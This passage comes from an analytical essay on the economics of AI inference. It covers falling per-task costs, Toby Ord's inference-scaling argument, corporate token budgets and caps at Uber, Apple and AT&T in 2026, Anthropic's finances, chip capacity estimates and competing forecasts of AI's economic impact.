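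The rate of decline also determines how much a high starting price matters. A job that costs ten times as much at release takes another 0.9 years to become affordable if costs fall 13-fold a year, but another 4.5 years if they fall 40% a year.

The cost of a given capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, though the formula assumes a steady rate. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score drops 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the rate slows evenly over those two years and then stays at 32%, the first 100-fold fall takes about 1.4 years and the next takes 2.8. Denain's two-year estimate for a 100-fold fall therefore looks reasonable, but it does not justify assuming another 100-fold fall in the two years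 after that.

The affordable cost in the formula also has to exclude expenses that don't fall over time. If a customer can spend $500 on a job but needs $400 of it to pay an engineer to check the result, the cost of inference has to fall to $100. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, the wait increases from 1.8 years to 2.4.

### What could make the wait longer

Some of the measured fall may come from contamination, where training on a benchmark's questions, or on close copies of them, inflates a model's score. Zhu was able to check for this in nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models from different years, even after accounting for overall capability. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the years.

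Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it lowered the estimated annual fall in prices from 40–59%, depending on the statistical method, to 29–32%. A price index depends on the measured distance between models, which can shrink even when their ranking stays the same. Under Zhu's main method, the reduction in the estimate was too uncertain to establish.

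Contamination may be a greater problem when tracking only the cheapest model. One inflated score has little effect on an average over hundreds of models, but a cheap model with an inflated score sets the measured price until a cheaper one replaces it. The method therefore tends to select the models with the most misleading scores. Contamination would not account for all of a 13-fold yearly fall, however. Even if the true rate were half that, at 6.5-fold a year, prices would fall 100-fold in about two and a half years.

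Denain also worries about distilled models, which seem more brittle than the models they imitate and do especially well on benchmarks. A distilled model that has copied solutions to familiar problems may fail on unusual ones, so customers with unusual problems may have to stay with the expensive model, whose price hardly falls. This is Denain's impression, given without measurements.

There is probably also a size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent, however well it is trained. Denain doesn't say what that size is. Once models reach it, further savings have to come from shorter reasoning, better serving software and better chips. If better chips were the only remaining source of savings, and computing kept getting 1.4 times cheaper a year, the rate Ord used in his forecast for o3, a 100-fold fall in cost would take almost 14 years. The slow fall in the cost of older capabilities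 may be an early sign that models are nearing this minimum size, but it could also reflect a lack of interest in making weak models even cheaper.

The most serious limit applies even if costs keep falling quickly. By the time today's best capability is cheap, a better and more expensive one will be on sale. Denain's argument holds for a company that wants its invoices sorted, since last year's model can do that as well as it ever could. But a company that has to match rivals who use the best model available pays the release price again with every generation, so Ord's argument applies to it.

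Customers on a fixed budget are in between. Suppose a new capability costs $1,000 a task at release, and a customer can pay $10. At 13-fold a year, the wait is 1.8 years. A year later, a better model offers the next capability for $3,000, in line with the slowest rise in frontier costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. That one has to become 300 times cheaper, which takes 2.2 years. Developers released the two capabilities 12 months apart, but the customer gets them about 17 months apart. In general,

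customer's rate of progress ÷ frontier's rate of progress = log(F) ÷ (log(F) + log(G)),

where F is the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year and G is the factor by which the frontier cost rises. With F at 13 and G at 3, the customer sees progress at 70% of the frontier's pace. If G is 18, the fastest rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, the pace drops to 47%, and the customer falls more than six months further behind the frontier each year.

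## Effects on adoption and access

A company's AI bill can rise while prices fall, because it depends on three things:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks.

Suppose that over a year the price per token drops to a fifth, each task uses eight times as many tokens, and a company gives its models three times as many tasks. Its bill becomes 1/5 × 8 × 3 = 4.8 times as large, rising from $100,000 to $480,000. The cost per task rose by only 60%, since 8 ÷ 5 is 1.6, and the extra tasks account for the rest of the increase. Ord's argument concerns the rise in cost per task. The company may have tripled its tasks simply because it found more work worth giving to a model.

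A price cut did not make Claude Fable 5.1 cheaper per task than its predecessor, Fable 5, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared them in September at their maximum reasoning settings. Anthropic had cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 per task. But Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and the cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.76.

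Google cut the price of a million output tokens from $9 to $7.50 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and says the model uses about 17% fewer of them, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. Output for the same work therefore costs about 31% less. A customer who then gives the model 45% more work pays about as much for output as before.

### Corporate token budgets in 2026

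Early in 2026, several technology companies encouraged their employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called tokenmaxxing. Meta held an internal competition for token use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported that the fad was fading by July. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. If that doubled every two months for a year, it would reach $256 million a month.

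Uber ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools, and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, three times the planned rate (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become, so part of the overrun was a bad forecast. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, was more concerned about the benefits, and said it was very hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers.

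Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculated that an engineer using two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of Uber's software engineers in the US.

A limit of $3,000 a month is generous if agents are as cheap as METR's data suggest. LessWrong's estimate for successful runs is 3% of the cost of a $120-an-hour engineer, or $3.60 for an hour's worth of the engineer's work. At that rate, $3,000 buys more than 800 hours of work a month, roughly what five engineers do. An employee who still runs out of money is probably paying for failed runs, work of little value or a needlessly expensive model. Alternatively, everyday work may cost far more, relative to a person's pay, than METR's tidy tasks do.

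There is good evidence of waste. Amazon dropped its leaderboard after finding that employees were using extra computing to climb it, according to Zhang Yaqi (2026) in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. AT&T, Meta and Walmart also set limits, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing*. The heaviest-spending firms were paying $7,500 per employee a month. Anthropic had also made heavy use more expensive for some customers by moving from a flat fee to charges based on use, so they began paying for every extra token their agents used.

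Databricks, which sells data software, told an audience in June that it set no limit on its engineers' AI spending. In October, Apple reduced the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Over 20 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,000 a month, which is still more than Uber's limit for two tools. Some other Apple teams get only $25 a day, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026), and the company has encouraged staff to use cheaper models or ones that run on their own devices.

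Companies can also spend less without reducing their use of AI by sending easy work to cheaper models. AT&T uses a router, a program that estimates how complex each query is and whether a cheaper model can handle it. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reported that this cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell 2%. If the 2% means the success rate fell from 90% to about 88%, the cost of each success still fell by as much as 55%.

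AT&T wants to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat. It plans to raise the share of queries that go to open-weight models from 40% to between 60% and 70%. If all other queries go to Anthropic and OpenAI, AT&T could handle 50% to 100% more queries in total without sending the two companies more than it does now.

Such choices slow the adoption of the best models, as Ord predicted. In August, the investor Tunguz found that six models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They delivered about 77% of the best models' performance for 2.5% of Fable 5's price. According to data from the payments company Ramp, a month after its launch Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11% of their spending on Anthropic. Price only partly explains this small share, because Anthropic also had to suspend access to Fable 5 for a time soon after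 releasing it.

### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The previous version cost $10 and $50. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3, a mid-priced model. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open-weight model from China, costs $0.14 and $0.27, as Willison (2026) noted in August. An output token from Fable 5.2 costs about 150 times as much as one from V4 Flash.

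The table instead compares models by cost per task, using results that Artificial Analysis published on 1 and 2 September. The second set appeared in a comparison of mid-priced models (2026). The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
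| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 66 | $3.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 65 | $2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 61 | $1.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 61 | $0.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra high | 61 | $0.55 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight), maximum | 60 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 |

The last five points are expensive. Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting costs almost seven times as much as Muse Spark 1.3. Even the last point, from 65 to 66, adds more than a dollar to the cost of each task.

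By late November the range was wider. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists Muse Wonder, the strongest Meta model on the page, at 44 points and $6.95 a task. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 points at 14 cents a task, about a fiftieth of the price. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table.

Longer jobs cost more. Artificial Analysis found in July that Claude Opus 5, at its maximum setting, cost $17.79 a task on a test of extended office work by agents. Fable 5 cost $22.30 a task and did worse, so the most expensive model is not always the best.

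### Whether everyone gets the same AI

In the early years of ChatGPT, about a dollar a day bought anyone the best AI assistant available, and nobody could get a better one by paying more. Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as the man on the street corner. He argued in the Forethought essay that inference scaling ends this equality, because when a model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer, people with more money can buy better answers. OpenAI had already introduced a $200-a-month plan alongside its $20 one, with access to the version that used the most inference. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that inference scaling would "certainly" create inequality in access.

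Users can now pay for better answers. Fable 5.1 has five reasoning settings, and its score rises from 58 at the lowest to 66 at the highest, which uses 11 times as many output tokens. Anthropic also charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster.

Cheap subscriptions still include the best models. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to individuals on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and Pro, the cheapest, launched at $20 a month. Subscribers on cheaper plans do, however, reach their usage limits sooner.

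In June, Willison was getting about $1,000 of tokens a month, at list prices, from each of two $100 subscriptions. If a $20 plan has the same ratio of tokens to price, it provides about $200 of tokens a month. That is enough for 53 tasks at Fable 5.1's maximum setting, or 11 of the longer office tasks at Opus 5's cost. An Apple engineer with a $200 daily limit can spend that month's amount in one day.

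Individuals nevertheless get much more for each dollar than large companies do. Willison notes that companies the size of Uber can no longer buy the discounted plans, so they pay about ten times as much for the same tokens. This partly offsets the inequality Ord describes, for as long as developers accept such low margins on individual subscribers.

People who pay nothing can also get a capable model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 free in its app when it released the model in July. The model tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. All three cost between 21 and 32 cents a task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The free app may use less reasoning than the test did, so its answers may be somewhat worse than the score suggests.

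The lag between cheaper models and the best ones can be short. In June, the best open-weight models scored 44 on the index and Fable 5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the new open-weight model Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. Fable 5.1 then raised the top score again, and by early September GLM-5.3 was six points behind it.

Models that score within a few points of each other on an index can differ more in how much useful work they do. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Someone limited to last season's best model, or to one at half the price, would complete about half as many of these projects. The cheaper model is probably good enough for help with letters or homework, but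 the difference affects the income of a freelancer whose competitors can run Fable 5.2 all day. That freelancer would quickly use up a $20 plan.

Some restrictions on access have nothing to do with the cost of inference. Anthropic blocks or limits Fable 5.2 on many questions about cybersecurity and biology, and gives its more capable Mythos models only to security teams and scientists who pass a verification process. Google initially offered its security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and selected partners, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Customers who do not qualify cannot buy these capabilities at any price, and cheaper inference alone will not make them available to everyone.

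### The running costs of open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model don't pay for its training, but they do pay for the chips and electricity to run it, or pay another company to run it for them. Ord argues that open-weight models become less attractive if developers improve models mainly by having them reason for longer, because more of the total cost then falls on the user. He applies the same reasoning to stolen models. A thief avoids the training cost but still has to pay for inference, which would be the larger expense for anyone using the model on the scale of a leading developer's customers.

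Running a large model privately can cost more than paying for it by the token. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 gigabytes, more than two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold. Suppose a company rents a suitable server for $10 an hour (an invented price), or $240 a day. For the same money, it could buy about 890 million output tokens a day from a provider charging 27 cents per million. The provider, which keeps its chips busy by sharing them among many customers, is cheaper unless the company needs at least that many tokens a day and its server can produce them.

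Some of these models are so cheap to run that the price of each use hardly matters. V4 Flash costs less than 4 cents a task on a set of Artificial Analysis tests, The Decoder reported. On one of those tests, which covers business strategy and operations, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro but cost $3.48 a task, compared with 3 cents for V4 Pro. For a million such tasks, a company would pay about $3.5 million for Fable 5 and $30,000 for V4 Pro. Fable 5 would be worth the higher price only if its better results added at least $3.45 in value per task.

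Open-weight models lose much of this price advantage as they approach the frontier. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 cost 94 cents per task on the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that scored two points higher, cost $1.04. In September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost more per task than Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model that scored one point higher. Users who download an open-weight model avoid the cost of training, but running the best ones still costs about as much per task as using their closed rivals.

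## Effects on AI companies, total capacity and the economy

A software company spends most of its money developing its program, and each extra customer then costs it very little. Ord argued in the Forethought essay that AI companies had been similar, spending heavily on training and little on each new user. Such companies gain by setting low prices and attracting as many customers as they can, so the industry tends to end up with a few large firms. Ord expected inference scaling to disrupt this pattern and perhaps leave more room for smaller companies.

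The reason lies in the average cost of a use:

average cost = training cost ÷ number of uses + inference cost per use.

Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training. One handles ten billion uses and the other one billion.

| Inference cost per use | Average cost, larger company | Average cost, smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $0.11 | $1.01 |
| $1 | $1.10 | $2.00 |

The smaller company's costs are nine times as high as its rival's when models give quick answers, but less than twice as high when they reason at length. In the second case, a somewhat more efficient model could make up the difference.

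Larger companies can also run inference at a lower cost per token, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 chips running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. To generate each token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory, and each read serves everyone using the rack at that moment. By Epoch AI's idealised formulas, a rack with 87 simultaneous users produces about a seventh as many tokens per second as one with 870, so each token costs about seven times as much. Beyond roughly 870 users, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output and more users bring no further saving, so a company that can keep a few racks full gets nearly all of the cost reduction.

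Flat monthly fees also suit software better than AI. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chat. Two subscribers who make the same number of requests can therefore cost a company very different amounts, which helps explain why Anthropic moved some customers to usage-based pricing.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Epoch AI, using reports from The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its spending on inference for customers at $2.7 billion. That left $1.8 billion towards the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for research and training. Because Anthropic spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on inference, it would have needed about $10 billion of revenue to cover the $4.1 billion. A software company that spent 20 cents of each dollar on serving customers would have needed about $5 billion.

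Revenue then grew much faster than computing costs. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing of 2 November. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or about 59% of revenue. In 2025, research, training and inference together came to about 150% of revenue.

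Inference alone must have taken a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue than before, because at 60 cents of each dollar it would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the company spent on all its computing. If Anthropic divided its computing evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, inference took about 29 cents of each dollar. A company can charge well above the cost of a use even if Ord is right that a larger market can lower that cost only so far.

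Anthropic nevertheless made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Those contracts may have supported research as well as customers, but they illustrate a problem that software companies rarely have. When demand outruns a company's own chips, it has to rent more at whatever price the owners ask, so the newest customers can cost more to serve than the earlier ones. (The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.)

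The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, this equals 13 years of revenue or 22 years of computing costs. Long contracts make inference less of a per-use cost. Once Anthropic has agreed to pay for a chip, it pays nearly as much whether the chip is idle or busy, so another query costs almost nothing until the chips are fully used. After that, more queries require more contracts. If demand is lower than expected, the company will have good reason to sell spare capacity cheaply.

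Investors had already lent money based on expected demand. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt associated with the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. OpenAI is making a similar bet. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

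### How many copies can run at once

Money cannot immediately buy more chips than exist. With a fixed stock,

tasks in progress = total inference capacity ÷ inference per task,

so 100 times as much inference per task means a hundredth as many tasks at once.

Ord considered what happens when a developer finishes a new model. The chips that trained it are then free to run copies of it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that they could run millions. If the developer had reached the same capability by using 100 times as much inference compute per task instead of more pre-training, the model could start on only 1% as many tasks, and its immediate effect on the world would be correspondingly smaller.

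Longer inputs reduce capacity in the same way. Epoch AI's model assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6 at a minimum of 35 tokens per second per user. The chips could then produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens, as in a long agent run, output drops to 500 million tokens a second because the chips have to reread the record of the whole session for every new token.

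Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. The demand figures are rough, based partly on the number of tokens that Google and other providers process and partly on assuming that all software engineers who use AI daily use it as much as those at Meta or Apple. If the trends continue, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

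Epoch AI's November estimate of growth for agents is higher, at 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li) combines chip sales with the index of inference performance from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). Because the estimate is based on sales, it may include chips that are not yet installed in a data centre.

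If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would make up for a 100-fold increase in inference per task in about three years. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take almost five years. Better models and software should shorten the wait. If they cut the inference needed for a given task to a third each year, in line with the fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found, capacity growing 4.6-fold a year would make up for the increase in about 21 months.

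Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the hardware now on order could run. They take projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production, convert these into a number of chips, and multiply by the number of agent sessions each chip can support. With today's best models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. Because agents can run for all 168 hours of the week, this would take only about 33 to 170 million agents running at once. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

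These figures assume that all of the hardware runs agents day and night. In practice, developers will keep many chips for training, and slow construction could leave others unused. Li and Bye also count an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, although agents often work much faster and the quality of their work varies.

Ord's hundredfold increase in inference would reduce the total to the working hours of 1.4 to 7 million employees, or at most 7% of the number of American knowledge workers. A tenfold increase would leave the hours of 14 to 70 million, enough to affect the economy considerably. So whether there would be only a few human-level systems at first depends on how much more inference they need than today's agents.

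A developer with a very valuable model could also obtain chips that other companies are using. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing capacity serves users other than the leading AI developers, and the total stock tripled in 2025. As Ord noted, inference is easier to spread over many sites than training, so the developer would not have to wait for one enormous power supply before adding capacity.

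### The price of the first human-level systems

If pre-training had kept scaling as it did up to GPT-4, Ord would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human workers. Their owners could have put them to work at a large profit, then used the proceeds to rent more chips and run more copies. Each tenfold increase in inference compute may multiply the running cost by up to ten, which would slow this cycle. The higher cost could even make the first human-level systems more expensive than human workers. Researchers would then have time to study the systems for safety and demonstrate them to world leaders before the systems transformed the economy.

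Ord accepts that "human-level" is vague, since AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. A clearer question for each job is whether the first system to do it better than a person costs more or less than the person's wage.

Agents seem to cost about 3% of what a person would charge for METR's software tasks, so inference per task would have to rise about 33-fold before they cost as much as people. After a 100-fold rise they would cost three times as much, but people would stay cheaper for only five to eight months if the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 13-fold a year. At the same rates, a $120-an-hour engineer would stay cheaper than Ord's $10,000-an-hour system for 1.7 to 2.7 years. The longer period would give governments and safety researchers a useful amount of time, but the shorter one might end before they had finished their tests.

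A shortage of chips could keep the price high for longer, even for a system that is cheap to run. If an agent costs $3.60 to do an hour of an engineer's work, but the available chips can run only a small fraction of the agents that employers want, employers will bid up the price towards the $120 they would otherwise pay an engineer. The seller then makes a large profit, which it would not if the high price reflected high running costs, and can spend that profit on more chips. Ord's feedback loop therefore still operates, as fast as manufacturers can supply the chips.

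### Two forecasts of economic impact

Ord expects AI's effect on the economy to lag further and further behind its demonstrated capabilities, because each new capability costs more at release than the one before. The analyst who estimated the cost of METR's runs concluded instead that affordability adds no delay, and that automation should arrive at about the time METR's trend in time horizons suggests. On this view, spending more on inference relative to human wages would give companies capabilities beyond that trend, so it could only bring automation forward.

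The two forecasts differ on several things that researchers could measure.

| What to observe | Ord's forecast | No extra delay from cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' cost relative to people's on the longest tasks they can do | Rises with each generation | Stays about level |
| Time horizons under a cap set as a share of human cost | Fall further behind uncapped horizons | Grow at the same pace |
| When companies automate a job | After the price has fallen | Once a model does the job reliably |
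| A large price cut for an existing model | Opens up many new uses | Opens up few, since the useful ones were already affordable |

METR's data support the second forecast on the first two points, at least for well-defined software tasks. The evidence on the other two is less decisive. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, so many customers evidently did not wait for lower prices. But revenue rises both when companies automate more tasks and when each task costs more, so the increase doesn't show how much more they automated. A count of completed tasks would be more useful.

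AI use has also spread well beyond software companies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, carried out with the polling company Ipsos and published in August 2026. One in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

The next two years of chip production should be a better test. Li and Bye project that the leading developers' annualised revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing at the recent fivefold rate. If only 20% of the planned computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Demand would have to grow faster than it has, prices would have to fall, or many of the chips would sit unused. A fivefold price cut would reduce this revenue to between $0.5 and $1.1 trillion, roughly in line with the projection.

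If prices drop and companies quickly find new work for agents, then cost was limiting their use, as Ord argues. A glut of cheap, idle agents would suggest that the agents were not yet good enough, or that employers had not worked out how to use them. Epoch AI warned of a shortage in May and raised the possibility of a glut in October, which suggests how uncertain demand is.

### Delays that cheaper inference would not remove

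For many tasks, inference is already a small expense. According to Epoch AI, an hour of debugging by an engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10. For such tasks, other sources of delay may matter more than the price of inference.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that when programmers used AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This may be because writing code is only part of the work of releasing software. If coding made up about 36% of that work, writing code 2.8 times as fast and doing everything else at the old pace would raise releases by 30%. Even instant, free coding would then raise them by only 56%.

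With the same proportions, the price of inference matters little at present and would have a large effect only if it approached the price of labour. A 100-hour project at $120 an hour costs $12,000, with $4,320 for coding and $7,680 for everything else. An agent that codes for 3% of the human cost lowers the total to about $7,810. Halving the agent's price would save another $65, less than 1% of the total. If the agent cost ten times as much, the project would still be 25% cheaper than without it. At three times the human cost, coding would cost almost $13,000 and the company would leave the work to its engineers.

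The weak response in downloads suggests that low demand also limits the value of extra software. Cheaper tokens or more capable programmers would not raise that demand.

Quality is another obstacle. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An employer with such tasks still has to pay someone to correct the results, even if the first draft cost little.

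Some work also has to happen in sequence. According to a July report listed by Epoch AI, limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could delay an explosive acceleration of progress, even if AI had automated AI research and supplied millions of virtual researchers. If an experiment takes a month and its result determines the next experiment, a thousand more agents will not produce the second result any sooner.
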